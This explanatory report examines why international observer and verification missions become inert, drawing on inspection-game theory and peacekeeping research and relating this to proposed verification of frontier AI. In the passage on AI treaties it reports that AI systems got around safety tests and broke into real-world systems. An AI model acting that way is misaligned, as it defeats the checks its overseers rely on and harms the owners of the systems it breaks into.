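# Why international observer and verification missions become inert, and what AI treaties should learn

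## What observer and verification missions do, and when one counts as inert

International observer and verification missions check whether states and armed groups keep their commitments. Governments send some missions for a few months and maintain others as permanent organisations. An observer mission watches a ceasefire or a similar commitment and reports what it sees. A verification body compares a party's declarations and conduct with an agreement, usually through inspections. Its staff may audit a reactor's fuel records, count missiles or take samples at a chemical plant. Observers and inspectors rarely have any power to punish a violator, and the value of the information they supply depends on what others do with it.

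Some missions have kept that value for decades. Others have become inert, meaning that their findings no longer affect what the parties or their foreign backers decide, even though the missions still have offices, vehicles and annual budgets.

### Three families of mission

Ceasefire observers came first. On 29 May 1948 the UN Security Council called for a ceasefire in Palestine and decided that a UN mediator, helped by military observers, should supervise it. The observers became the United Nations Truce Supervision Organization (UNTSO), which UNTSO's *Mandate* describes as the first UN peacekeeping mission. The UN has since deployed more than 140 peace missions of various kinds, and ceasefire monitoring is among their most frequently assigned tasks, according to a dataset described in UN Today.

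Arms inspectors work under treaties. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects nuclear material under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons promised never to make them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has done similar work for the Chemical Weapons Convention since that treaty took effect in 1997. The United States and the Soviet Union sent their own teams to each other's bases under their missile treaties, starting with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and used no international body.

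The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) runs a third kind of mission, field monitoring by civilians. The OSCE's *First CSCE field operations deployed* records that the first three missions started work on 8 September 1992 in Kosovo, Sandjak and Vojvodina, all then in Yugoslavia. Their tasks included promoting dialogue between the authorities and local communities. The OSCE has never launched a peacekeeping operation, but the International Peace Institute (2016) counted more than 700 of its civilian monitors in Ukraine.

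### Mandate, consent and access

A mission's mandate is the decision or treaty text that fixes what it may do, where, and for how long. *Is the Future of UN Peacekeeping its Past?* (Novosseloff 2022), a study of the UN's older observer missions, gives an example from 1958, when the Security Council sent about 300 military observers to Lebanon with a six-month mandate to ensure that nobody was moving fighters or weapons illegally across the country's borders. UNTSO's mandate, by contrast, is open-ended and needs no renewal (Better World Campaign, *Middle East*).

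Consent is the inspected party's continuing agreement to the mission's presence and work. UN Peacekeeping's *Principles of peacekeeping* says that consent gives a mission its "freedom of action, both political and physical", and warns that consent from a party's leaders does not guarantee consent from its forces in a particular area. A party can also withdraw its consent. The OSCE's three missions in Yugoslavia lasted ten months. The OSCE ended them in July 1993, after their memorandum of understanding expired and the Yugoslav government refused to extend it.

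An access right is a written entitlement to enter places, see records, use equipment or speak to people. Under the IAEA's standard agreements, routine inspections cover only "strategic points", the places through which inspectors expect nuclear material to flow. Many states have also accepted an Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement with wider rights. According to the IAEA, it lets inspectors go to any building on a nuclear site, in most cases with 24 hours' notice, and with as little as two hours' when they are at the site for another inspection. A state may sign these agreements and still refuse to let inspectors in, so consent and access rights need separate names.

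The IAEA calls its system of declarations, inspections, seals and cameras "safeguards". A state declares how much nuclear material it holds and where. Inspectors compare the facility's records with the declaration, measure the stock, and leave tamper-proof seals and cameras to monitor it between visits.

Most such visits are routine inspections, which follow a schedule or quota and involve no accusation. A challenge inspection starts from an accusation. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state may request an inspection of any place in another member state if it explains its suspicion. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives. The OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of 41 governments, can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours of receiving the request. Afterwards, the council considers whether the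 accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If so, the accuser may have to pay part of the cost. The IAEA's nearest equivalent is the special inspection, which the agency can seek without an accusation from another state when a government's explanations are inadequate.

States also check each other's compliance without asking permission, using their own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence, known as national technical means. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes early missile treaties under which the United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites, and presumably spies, to track each other's weapons. National intelligence agencies also give international inspectors tips about suspect sites.

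Attribution means stating which party committed a violation. It is a separate step from stating that a violation occurred, and often a more contentious one. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council had before it a finding that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" Syrian government forces had carried out several chemical attacks in March 2017. According to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the OPCW's staff had never before formally charged a member state with using chemical weapons.

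### A chain of four links

Every mission in these families depends on four links in sequence: access, detection of what matters, reporting, and response. The chance that a violation meets a response is the product of the chances that each link holds, given that the earlier ones have held. If any link has no chance of holding, the violation will not meet a response, however strong the other links are.

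A mission can lose access to some sites and keep it at others. The IAEA (2025) reported in November that its inspectors had returned to Iran and visited many of the facilities unaffected by the June military attacks. It had not yet resumed full inspections at the attacked sites or determined the status of Iran's enriched uranium.

A mission can fail to detect violations even when it has access to every site on its list. The IAEA's older safeguards concentrated on the facilities that states declared, and Baker finds that they repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Reporting is weak when a mission records that shells fell but not who fired them, or when the report reaches only governments that would rather not read it.

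Other bodies decide how to respond to what a mission finds. The IAEA describes safeguards as, among other things, the "trigger" for responses by the international community. In *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Trapp (2019) explains that under the OPCW's rules, the permanent staff establish facts, while the Executive Council judges compliance and can ask a state to put matters right by a deadline. If the state does not, the conference of all member states may restrict its rights or recommend collective measures. The conference can also refer grave cases to the UN Security Council, which alone can authorise force. Trapp, who spent 13 years in senior posts at the OPCW, judges that this system worked well until the chemical attacks in Syria. After those attacks and the poisoning in Salisbury, England, geopolitical rivalry split the governments on the OPCW's decision-making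 bodies, and they began to dispute whether its investigators should say who carried out attacks at all.

A mission's staff therefore control only the middle steps of the chain. The inspected party can block the first step, and the mission's sponsors can block the last.

### Inert, closed, failed or quiet

A mission is inert if it continues to exist while a link remains broken. This excludes missions that shut down after losing a link and missions that restore it. Inertness is easy to confuse with failure, or with the calm of a mission whose parties are complying.

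| Condition | Staff and budget | State of the chain | What an outsider can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inert | Continue | At least one link stays broken | Refused visits, complaints no longer filed, reports without follow-up, renewals without debate |
| Closed | End | No longer operating | An expiry date, a withdrawal or a formal decision to shut |
| Failed | May continue or end | Did not prevent or expose a major breach | Renewed fighting, or a banned weapons programme that others uncover |
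| Quiet because the parties comply | Continue | Intact, with little need for a response | Visits on schedule, answers to inspectors' questions, a prompt reaction to the occasional violation |

Closure is the easiest of these to recognise. The OSCE's *Closed field operations and related field activities* gives start and end dates for each former mission, including the Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine, which ran from March 2014 to March 2022. A structure can last for decades before anyone closes it. The Minsk Process, also on the list, was set up in 1992 to settle the conflict over Nagorno-Karabakh and formally ended only on 30 November 2025.

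A mission can fail quickly and close without ever becoming inert. The UN sent observers to Syria in April 2012 to monitor a halt in the violence, but hostilities resumed and, Novosseloff records, the mission had to withdraw by August. If the Security Council had kept it in Damascus for another twenty years with its observers confined to their hotel, it would have been both failed and inert.

Much of the IAEA's work belongs in the last row of the table. In 2024 the agency applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. Very little of this makes the news, but the lack of coverage is not evidence of a broken link.

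Several signs of inertness can also have innocent explanations. A government may stop filing complaints because the mission has succeeded and its neighbour no longer violates the ceasefire, or because the mission is inert and complaints seem pointless. These cases are hard to tell apart from outside, especially for long-lived missions such as UNMOGIP, the UN's military observer group in Kashmir. Renewals are ambiguous too. UN Today reports that member states have kept renewing peace missions while the Security Council has become more divided, and takes this as a sign that they still value the UN's role. But renewing a small mission may simply be less trouble than arguing about its closure. Refused visits are less ambiguous. The best evidence is usually what happened after the last serious violation: whether the mission reached the place, whether it named anyone, and whether any government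 acted differently as a result.

### Four rival explanations

Why missions become inert is disputed. One explanation is political, that a mission can do only as much as the parties and their backers want. Novosseloff observes that in the surviving Cold War missions at least one permanent member of the Security Council has a direct interest in the conflict, and that these powers often preferred the status quo to the risk of reigniting it. A UN official told her that the terms of a settlement were "above their pay grade". If politics is decisive, missions with nearly identical mandates should fare very differently in different conflicts, and a single mission should become more or less active as relations between the parties change.

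Others put more weight on the design of the mandate. A mission may become inert even where the parties began in good faith if its mandate limits inspectors to declared sites, omits attribution or sets no end date. Baker's comparison of nuclear agreements gives this view some support, since the strongest widely used systems have no known major failures, while weaker predecessors missed serious violations. If this view is right, better rules should bring better results even when relations between the parties stay the same.

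A third possible explanation is the mission's own incentives. Staff who need a party's consent have a reason to avoid offending it, and a headquarters has a reason to keep a mission open. Seconded staff, whom member states select and often pay, may also feel loyal to those states. The Chemical Weapons Convention tries to guard against this by forbidding OPCW staff to take instructions from any government. UN Peacekeeping's principles urge missions to stay rigorously impartial even when they fear retaliation, and warn that a mission that fails to do so may lose the parties' consent anyway. If these incentives affect what missions publish, internal files should contain findings that the published reports leave out.

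The last view is that many of these missions are not inert. Novosseloff argues that the older observer missions do discreet preventive work by reassuring each side that someone impartial is watching the line and by settling small incidents before they grow. Lower violence where observers are present, or a rise in violence after they leave, would support this, after accounting for how the UN chooses where to send them. But she also writes that monitoring helps negotiations at the start and undermines them when they drag on for decades, and that the mission ends up as only the "protector of the status quo".

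These explanations overlap, and political causes are especially hard to separate from design faults. The parties and their backers write the mandate, so a weak text may simply reflect weak political will. Nor does a successful reform prove that drafting was the problem. Governments greatly strengthened nuclear inspections after Iraq came close to a bomb despite them, but the alarm that led to the new rules may also have made governments more willing to enforce them. The distinction matters for a new treaty because drafters can correct a design fault but cannot make a government willing to be inspected.

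### Why governments discuss an inspectorate for AI

Drafters of AI treaties now face that problem. A frontier AI model is one at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Developers train and run such models with large amounts of compute, or computing work, which they count in operations or chips. The chips sit in data centres, buildings that house thousands of them with power and cooling, so inspectors have something physical to look for. Baker argues that inspectors could check specialised chips much as they check nuclear material, if engineers first develop ways to do it without exposing the owner's data and software.

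The demand for inspection comes from rivalry as well as from the technology. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies warned that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing development together. A rule that binds competitors needs a way to catch cheating. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from some twenty countries called for exploring an institution able to "enable verification" because AI systems had got around safety tests and broken into real-world systems (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The European Union backs the idea. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that Washington resists international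 regulation because it believes regulation would hold back innovation. The consent of a country that is home to several of the leading developers is therefore in doubt before anyone has written a mandate.

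## Theory: when inspection deters cheating

A government has to decide whether to accept inspectors and, if it does, whether to obey the agreement. Game theorists have studied the decision to obey since the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned mathematical work on inspections. Political scientists have since asked why governments accept or refuse inspectors, and how inspection organisations behave.

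### The inspection game

An inspection game is a mathematical model of an inspector with limited resources who checks whether an inspectee obeys a rule it may gain by breaking. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the model's uses in arms control, auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) illustrates the logic with ticket checks on public transport in Munich. If the company never checked tickets, many passengers would stop buying them. If it checked everyone, everyone would pay, and the company would be paying inspectors who never caught anybody. It would then want to cut the checks, and fare dodging would return. Neither arrangement is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. In the only equilibrium, both sides act at random, so the company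 checks some passengers and some passengers travel without paying.

Suppose a ticket costs 2 euros, the fine is 40 euros and each check costs the company 1 euro. The company needs to check 5% of passengers, because a dodger's average fine is then 2 euros, the same as the fare. In equilibrium 2.5% of passengers dodge, which brings in just enough fines to pay for the checks. If fewer dodged, the company would save money by checking less, so some cheating remains. Avenhaus reports that Munich checked tickets about as often as the model recommends, yet its treasurer complained in 1997 that the inspectors recovered only half their cost. One reason, he suggests, is that habitual dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could check tickets, which would leave mainly inexperienced dodgers to be caught.

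Arms inspectors often have only a fixed number of visits. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, models a state that may cheat several times before the visits run out, for example by stealing nuclear material in batches. In the smallest case there are two periods, one visit, one intended violation, and a penalty for getting caught that equals the reward for cheating. An inspector who uses the visit in the first period leaves the state free to cheat in the second, so the inspector should use it in the first period with a probability of only one in three. The state cheats in the first period with the same probability. In the general model, a state that has seen the inspector use the last visit cheats whenever it still has something to gain.

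The state cheats less if the inspector can commit in advance to a random schedule and the state believes the commitment. Von Stengel shows that the state then obeys while visits remain and cheats only after the inspector has used them all. Without a commitment, an inspector who never encounters cheating has a reason to relax, and the state knows this. A treaty that fixes the number of visits but leaves their timing to chance comes close to the commitment the theory requires. A mission has no such commitment if its headquarters cancels patrols whenever the host objects.

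Hiding the timing of inspections helps too. Avenhaus considers a plant that inspectors examine thoroughly at the end of each year, when they are certain to find any violation. A cheating state's gain grows with the time before discovery. Without other visits, the penalty must exceed a full year's gain to deter cheating. One extra visit during the year, if it reliably detects earlier violations, cuts the necessary penalty to half a year's gain. If the state cannot observe when that visit takes place, a penalty of about 37% of a year's gain is enough.

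### A deterrence condition

Let G be what a state gains from a violation that goes unpunished, L what it loses if punishment follows, and q the chance of punishment. On average the violation is worth (1 − q)G − qL, while obeying is worth nothing either way. Cheating does not pay when

q > G / (G + L)

Avenhaus derives the same condition for arms control treaties, but his q is only the chance of detection, because he assumes that punishment follows. In observer missions, punishment may not follow detection, so q is the product of the chances of a visit, of detection, of a report and of a response.

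If G is 1 and L is 4, the threshold is 0.2. The table gives q for a mission that barely deters cheating, and for the same mission after its backers lose interest.

| Case | Visit | Detection | Report | Response | q | Average value of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backers willing to respond | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.216 | −0.08 |
| Backers lose interest | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.036 | +0.82 |
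| Backers lose interest, visits double | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.072 | +0.64 |
| Backers lose interest, inspectors perfect | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.100 | +0.50 |

Every link in the working mission looks fairly strong, yet q is only just above the threshold. If the chance of a response fell from 0.6 to 0.55, the state would expect to gain from cheating. Once that chance has fallen to 0.1, even perfect inspectors cannot deter the state, because q can never exceed the chance of a response. Deterring it without better inspection would require raising the penalty from 4 to about 27.

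A mission can therefore add patrols, cameras and staff without changing the decision of the government it watches. The OSCE's monitors in Ukraine, for instance, had no sanctions mechanism behind them. The same problem can arise when governments have penalties available. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on an opponent's violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. This is a critic's generalisation, but the mechanism is plausible because responding has drawbacks for the government that responds, and the simple condition omits them.

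Multiplying the four chances treats the links as independent, so that improving one does not affect the rest. In practice, a state that expects more visits may hide its activities better, and a mission that names a culprit may lose its next visit. A state can also choose to cheat when and where the links are weakest, which makes an average over all sites too optimistic.

The condition also covers only a single round. Over many rounds, a state that is caught may lose years of benefits from the agreement, which raises L. But the state also has many more chances to cheat, and an early success may be worth enough to make later punishment bearable.

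Finally, the model assumes no false alarms. Honesty is worth less to a state that might be falsely accused. If a false accusation has probability *a* and causes an honest state a loss of F, Avenhaus's version of the condition becomes q > (G + aF)/(G + L). A one-in-ten chance of a loss of 1 raises the threshold from 0.2 to 0.22, so the working mission in the table, at 0.216, would no longer deter cheating.

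Diplomats have long objected that such models treat governments that have ratified a treaty as likely cheats. Avenhaus replies that nobody can show that compliance is a state's best choice without working out what the state would get by violating the treaty. The reply is methodologically sound, but it does not help estimate G or L for a real government.

### When no level of inspection is acceptable

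In the inspection game, the state has already let the inspector in. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states so seldom agree to this, when an arms control agreement would spare both sides the cost of an arms race. They argue that fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain it, because a state can always open its territory until the other side is satisfied. But doing so is risky, because inspectors looking for banned weapons may also learn where a base is vulnerable, how small the ammunition stocks are, or where a ruler sleeps.

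In their model, one state could arm in secret, and the other could respond by attacking, imposing sanctions or arming itself. An agreement needs enough monitoring to make secret arming not worthwhile, but not so much that the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting what it learns than by keeping the agreement. Any level of monitoring between this floor and ceiling will work. If the floor is above the ceiling, no level is acceptable to both sides.

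The deterrence condition shows how a weak response makes this worse. If the chance of a report is 0.9 and the chance of a response is 0.6, the chance of a visit times the chance of detection must exceed 0.37. If the chance of a response is only 0.3, that product must exceed 0.74. Suppose the most access the inspected state can safely allow gives a product of 0.5. Then an agreement that is possible with committed backers becomes impossible when their commitment weakens, even if nothing about the weapons or the inspectors changes.

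Coe and Vaynman draw three conclusions:

- If a state's own spies and satellites can reach the floor, the parties can agree without inspectors.
- If they cannot, but inspections reveal nothing else of military value, an agreement is always possible, however tempting cheating may be.
- If inspections are necessary and reveal too much, there will be no agreement.

The gap between floor and ceiling depends on the weapon and on the country. Reactors and enrichment plants are large and few, so inspectors can check a ban on producing nuclear material without entering many military sites. To check a ban on turning that material into bombs, they would need access to many bases, because the work is quick and easy to disguise. A country with a free press and civilian-owned plants has less to lose from such visits than one that keeps its economy and army secret. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*,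 expects a similar conflict over AI data centres.

The historical evidence fits the argument well. Between the world wars the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open yards where spies could count them. They failed to limit armies and aircraft. France wanted inspections for these, but Britain resisted, partly because inspectors would have exposed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". In the talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept them on its own territory. The 1987 treaty became possible after negotiators narrowed the access. At a shared production site, a sensor could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

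Iraq in the 1990s is the most contested of Coe and Vaynman's cases. Inspectors needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that hid weapons programmes, but the same office guarded his life, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Coe and Vaynman report that almost all obstructed visits involved sites of this kind, citing research by Gregory Koblentz that uses captured recordings. They also claim that without the conflict between transparency and security, Iraq would have accepted full inspection and there would have been no war in 2003. That holds only if Washington cared mainly about the weapons, because if it wanted Saddam gone in any case, full inspection might not have saved him.

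Their theory explains why states fail to reach some agreements, but it also suggests one way an existing mission can become inert. The ceiling may fall after the parties sign, for example because relations worsen and the inspected state begins to fear an attack. We would then expect that state to close its most sensitive sites and leave the others open, which would keep inspectors busy where they are least likely to find anything. A refused visit would be evidence that the state fears an attack, and only sometimes that it is cheating.

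An international body could in principle ease the conflict by telling the other side only whether the inspected state is complying. But both sides would have to trust it. The other side may suspect that the body will suppress evidence, and the inspected state may suspect that foreign spies will join the inspection team, as the CIA reportedly did in Iraq. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, first examines why adversaries negotiate at all. If they have no interest in a bargain, better protection for secrets will not produce one.

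### Who needs a central monitor

Many treaties have no inspectors. In *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, Dai (2002) explains that whether a treaty has them depends on whether the victims of a violation have a government that wants to protect them, and on whether those victims can easily tell that someone has broken the rules and who it was.

| | Victims can easily detect violations | Victims cannot easily detect violations |
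|---|---|---|
| **Their government protects them** | Victims detect, governments complain (trade) | A central body monitors (nuclear non-proliferation, IMF lending) |
| **Their government does not protect them** | Victims and campaign groups monitor (human rights) | Campaign groups monitor (much environmental law) |

A firm shut out of a foreign market notices at once and can ask its government to file a complaint, but a state threatened by a neighbour's secret bomb may not notice until the first test. Governments therefore have a reason to pay for the IAEA, because they would be the victims and detecting a secret bomb themselves is expensive. They may still try to let others pay. Dai argues that a central body is easier to establish when a few states want it enough to bear the whole cost if necessary.

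By this reasoning, a mission should lose influence when its main backers no longer expect to be victims, or when they can get the same information more cheaply from their own satellites. They may keep funding it, since a small contribution is easy to continue, but they will no longer learn anything they need to know from its reports.

Dai's cases do not include ceasefires, which fit her table awkwardly. People under shellfire already know that the ceasefire has broken down, but they may need an observer to establish who fired first, in a way that outsiders will believe. A ceasefire mission that counts explosions but avoids saying who caused them therefore repeats what the parties already know and leaves out the finding they may need.

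Dai's theory explains how governments design monitoring, but she does not claim that they choose the most effective designs. She also separates collecting information from using it to change behaviour, so a well-funded central body may have excellent information and no influence. She warns against copying inspection systems from one treaty to another because an arrangement that states sustain in one field may have no backers in another.

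### Staff, routines and hypocrisy

The basic game assumes that the inspector wants to catch cheats. *A strategic theory of effective monitoring arrangements for international institutions*, published in the Journal of Theoretical Politics, drops this assumption. Monitors may fail to collect information, or may collude with a violator and withhold what they have found. Either failure lowers the chance of a report in the deterrence condition, and more visits would not fix the problem.

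The political scientists Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore offer a less conspiratorial account in *Rules for the World* (2004). They treat international organisations as bureaucracies with their own authority and habits. Staff follow rules because rules make their work consistent and defensible, but over time the rules can displace the purpose. Barnett and Finnemore use this to explain why UN Secretariat officials did not press for intervention during the Rwandan genocide of 1994. The officials had come to see consent and neutrality as the conditions of legitimate peacekeeping.

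This account includes a narrower idea, organisational self-preservation, in which a mission tries to keep the host's consent and stay open. If an inert mission is protecting itself, we would expect it to keep up its patrols, measure its success by their number, and soften its reports when the host complains. We would also expect its headquarters to resist closure even when governments are indifferent. Staff need not be cynical to act this way, since an officer who has learned that a frank report leads to a cancelled patrol may sincerely believe that a vague one protects the mission.

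Lipson (2002), in *Peacekeeping*, looks instead at outside pressures on an organisation. He uses organisation theorist Nils Brunsson's concept of organised hypocrisy, developed to explain why organisations' words, decisions and actions often diverge. An organisation that faces incompatible demands can satisfy one with a statement and another with its actions. Its formal structure is then only loosely connected to its behaviour. Lipson (2006), in *Dilemmas of Global Governance*, extends the argument from peacekeeping to international organisations in general.

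The theory implies that an observer mission can be useful to governments because it has no effect. When the public wants them to do something about a war, but confronting either side would hurt their own interests, governments can send observers to satisfy the public and then ignore the observers' reports to avoid a confrontation. The theory predicts that they will regularly renew such a mission and voice strong support for it, but give it no new powers. Better evidence would not make the mission effective, and might embarrass the governments that sent it. The mission can still be worth having, since governments that had to match their words with actions might have sent nobody.

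The two accounts differ over who keeps an inert mission running. If Barnett and Finnemore are right, resistance to closing or reforming it should come mostly from the staff and headquarters, whereas if Lipson is right, the resistance should come from governments, including some that complain about the cost.

### One silence, several explanations

If a mission reports a violation and no government reacts, the mission's backers may have judged the drawbacks of responding too great. They may already have known about the violation from their own intelligence, or they may have wanted a mission only for show. The staff may also have worded the report so cautiously that nobody could act on it. The lack of reaction is consistent with all four explanations, but each calls for a different remedy.

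Compliance is just as ambiguous, because a state may obey out of fear of punishment or because it had nothing to gain from cheating. Using the condition q > G/(G + L) to tell these cases apart requires values for G and L, which governments do not publish and may not know.

The models are also sensitive to small changes. In Avenhaus's example of the yearly inspection, the inspector's best plan changes from a fixed date to a random one solely because of a change in whether the state can observe the extra visit. He concludes that even people with long experience of inspection games can hardly predict the result of a new one. The arithmetic can show that one link is too weak for the others to compensate, but identifying the link that broke in a particular mission requires examining its record of visits, reports and decisions.

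## Statistics on many missions and treaties

Comparing many missions can show whether sending observers usually makes a difference and which kinds of organisation tend to stagnate, but it cannot show which link broke in a particular mission. Political scientists have built relevant datasets on civil wars, interstate rivalries, international organisations and arms control treaties.

### Whether peacekeepers make peace last

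In *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?* (2004), the political scientist Virginia Page Fortna examined 115 periods of peace in or after civil wars between 1947 and 1999. She defined peace as only the absence of war, so a hostile stand-off counted until the same parties resumed fighting. Peacekeepers went to 41 of these cases. Some were small groups of unarmed observers, and others were armed forces with orders to impose peace.

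In the raw figures, war resumed in 42% of the cases without peacekeepers and 39% of the cases with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. War resumed slightly more often in cases with a UN mission than in cases without one.

Governments do not choose where to send missions at random, however. The raw figures will overstate the effect of peacekeeping if governments pick easy cases and understate it if they pick hard ones. Fortna therefore first examined where missions went. Peacekeepers went to 11% of the wars that ended in victory for one side, just over 60% of those that ended in a peace treaty, and 78% of those that ended in an informal truce. Peace tends to last longest after a victory, because the loser is in no position to fight again. Missions that depended on the parties' consent were no more likely, and if anything less likely, to go where the parties had signed a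 treaty. On these measures, peacekeepers went to the harder cases.

She then estimated the risk that war would resume at any given time if peace had lasted until then. She held constant how the war ended, how long it lasted, how many people it killed, the country's wealth, the size of its army and several other factors. The results are hazard ratios, where 1 means no effect and 0.5 means half the risk. For the years after 1989, the ratio was 0.32 while peacekeepers were present, a risk almost 70% lower than without them. For the whole period it was 0.68, a difference that could be due to chance. Fortna considers this test too strict, because it doesn't count peace that holds after a mission leaves as part of the mission's effect. When that peace is counted, the ratio after 1989 drops to 0.16.

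| Type of mission | Cases, 1947–1999 | War resumed | Hazard ratio, 1947–1999 | Hazard ratio after 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 42% | 1 | 1 |
| Observers | 8 | 25% | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Traditional peacekeeping (lightly armed) | 13 | 46% | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Multidimensional (with large civilian staff) | 7 | 29% | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Enforcement | 13 | 46% | 1.88 | 0.57 |

Unarmed observers do remarkably well here, but the estimate rests on eight missions, two of which were followed by renewed war, so one or two different outcomes would change it a great deal. The post-1989 results come from only 55 cases, which is few for a model with so many variables, and Fortna advises caution. She also reports that Amitabh Dubey, using much the same data, found that peacekeepers had no significant effect on how long peace lasted.

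Even with a larger sample, a model can control only for things that somebody has measured. Observers need consent, and parties that agree to let them in may already be less inclined to fight than parties that refuse. That would make missions with consent look better than enforcement missions even if neither had any effect. Fortna's finding about treaties weakens this objection, since a signed treaty is a fair sign of willingness to stop fighting, but a government can be tired of war without signing one. Another bias probably makes peacekeeping look less effective, because historians are more likely to miss a ceasefire that collapsed within days if no peacekeepers were there to see it.

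### Whether peacekeepers delay a settlement

In Fortna's data, the Cyprus ceasefire of August 1974 is a success that was still holding when her records end in 1999. Critics of peacekeeping use Cyprus and the Golan Heights as their standard examples of failure, because missions there have stayed for decades without a settlement. Greig and Diehl (2005), in *The Peacekeeping-Peacemaking Dilemma*, compare such missions to tourniquets that nobody can remove, and ask whether peacekeepers make a settlement less likely.

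A mission that stops the fighting could plausibly help or hinder a settlement. The pause may build trust and let leaders negotiate without the political damage of talking to an enemy in the middle of a battle. But fighting also pushes the parties towards a settlement, because losses mount and each side learns what it could expect to win, so stopping it takes away some of that pressure.

Greig and Diehl studied enduring rivalries (pairs of states that clash repeatedly over many years) from 1946 to 1996 and 150 civil wars from 1946 to 1999. For each month they recorded whether UN peacekeepers were present, whether the parties held talks, and the outcome of any talks. They first estimated the chance that mediation or direct negotiation would take place, and then the chance that it would produce a partial or full settlement. They did not count a new ceasefire as a success, because the peacekeepers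 were supposed to be maintaining one already.

Talks between rival states were less likely when peacekeepers were present, and no other factor in the first model reduced the likelihood as much. Direct negotiations were also less likely to end in a full settlement. The effect on mediation was weaker. In civil wars, peacekeepers made no reliable difference to the success of talks. Neither argument predicts another of Greig and Diehl's findings, that talks became even less likely when violence broke out despite the peacekeepers. The failure may have discouraged both the parties and the mediators.

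These results come from only 11 UN operations in 10 rivalries. The two-step method corrects for talks being more common in some conflicts than in others, but not for where the UN sends peacekeepers. If they go to the rivalries that are hardest to settle, they will seem to prevent settlements even when they have no effect. The data include months with and without a mission in the same rivalry, which helps, but missions often arrive after a war that has itself changed the prospects for a deal. The model behind the finding on full settlements through negotiation also has an estimated correlation of 0.999 between the two steps. A value so close to 1 often means that the data are too sparse to distinguish the steps.

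Later research supports Fortna on the duration of peace. Hultman, Kathman and Shannon (2016), in *United Nations peacekeeping dynamics and duration post civil conflict peace*, take it as established that UN peacekeeping makes peace last longer after civil wars. They go on to argue that the number and type of personnel matter. Fortna could not test this, because her data classify missions by type but do not give the number or make-up of their personnel. Beardsley (2013), in *The UN at the peacemaking-peacebuilding nexus*, finds that UN involvement during a conflict can promote long-term stability when it includes peacekeepers, while condemnations alone do little. But these studies are about whether peace lasts, so they do not refute Greig and Diehl, who repeated their argument for policymakers in *Peacekeeping: A Barrier to Durable Peace?*

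The evidence that peacekeepers reduce the risk of renewed war is therefore fairly good, while the evidence that they delay settlements is suggestive and applies mainly to conflicts between states. The same mission could do both, and if it keeps violence down while the dispute stays unsettled, governments have a continuing reason to renew it. Neither study's dataset covers the missions' reports, so neither shows whether anyone uses them, and soldiers standing between two armies may prevent a war even if nobody at headquarters reads what they report.

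### Organisations that persist without results

Research on international organisations comes closer to the idea of inertness. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied 70 organisations set up to promote free trade among their members, from 1948 to 2013. Gray classified each organisation year by year, using its meetings and its members' trade, whereas earlier datasets usually counted an organisation as active from the day it was founded.

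For trade, Gray used the gravity model, a standard economic formula that predicts how much two countries should trade from the size of their economies, the distance between them and links such as a common language. An organisation is alive in a given year if it meets at least once and its members trade at least as much as the model predicts. It is a zombie if it still operates but its members trade less than predicted. It is dead if the *Yearbook of International Organizations* omits it or lists it as inactive. By this measure, about 52% were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead. An organisation can also recover. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African trade bloc, became a zombie in 1994, when its members were in conflict, and Gray counts it as alive again in 2013.

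*Death of international organizations* finds that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 no longer exist. Gray's share of dead organisations is lower, but the two figures are hard to compare because Gray's covers trade bodies over 65 years and the other covers organisations of every kind over two centuries.

She tested two main explanations for the differences. One was how much independent authority the staff exercised in practice, on a scale from none to making the main decisions. The other was how attractive the headquarters city was to good staff, which she measured by the extra pay the US State Department gives its own employees for living there. Organisations with more independent staff and headquarters in more attractive cities were more likely to be alive. Caricom, the Caribbean trade organisation, has its headquarters in Georgetown, Guyana, where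 the extra pay was 25% in 2007. Consultants reported that Caricom had trouble filling senior posts.

The result for staff authority is harder to interpret. Gray chose to measure the authority that staff exercise, because governments that want an organisation to fail might give it weak powers from the start. But an organisation whose staff exercise real authority is already active, so authority may be partly a sign of activity and only partly its cause. The supplements are also available only from 1997, and a city's hardships may reflect wider regional problems that the model misses. Another of her findings fits the political explanation better. In two of her three main models, organisations whose members had armed disputes with each other were more likely to be zombies. She suggests that hostile countries may create an organisation to prevent fighting and then let it fall into disuse.

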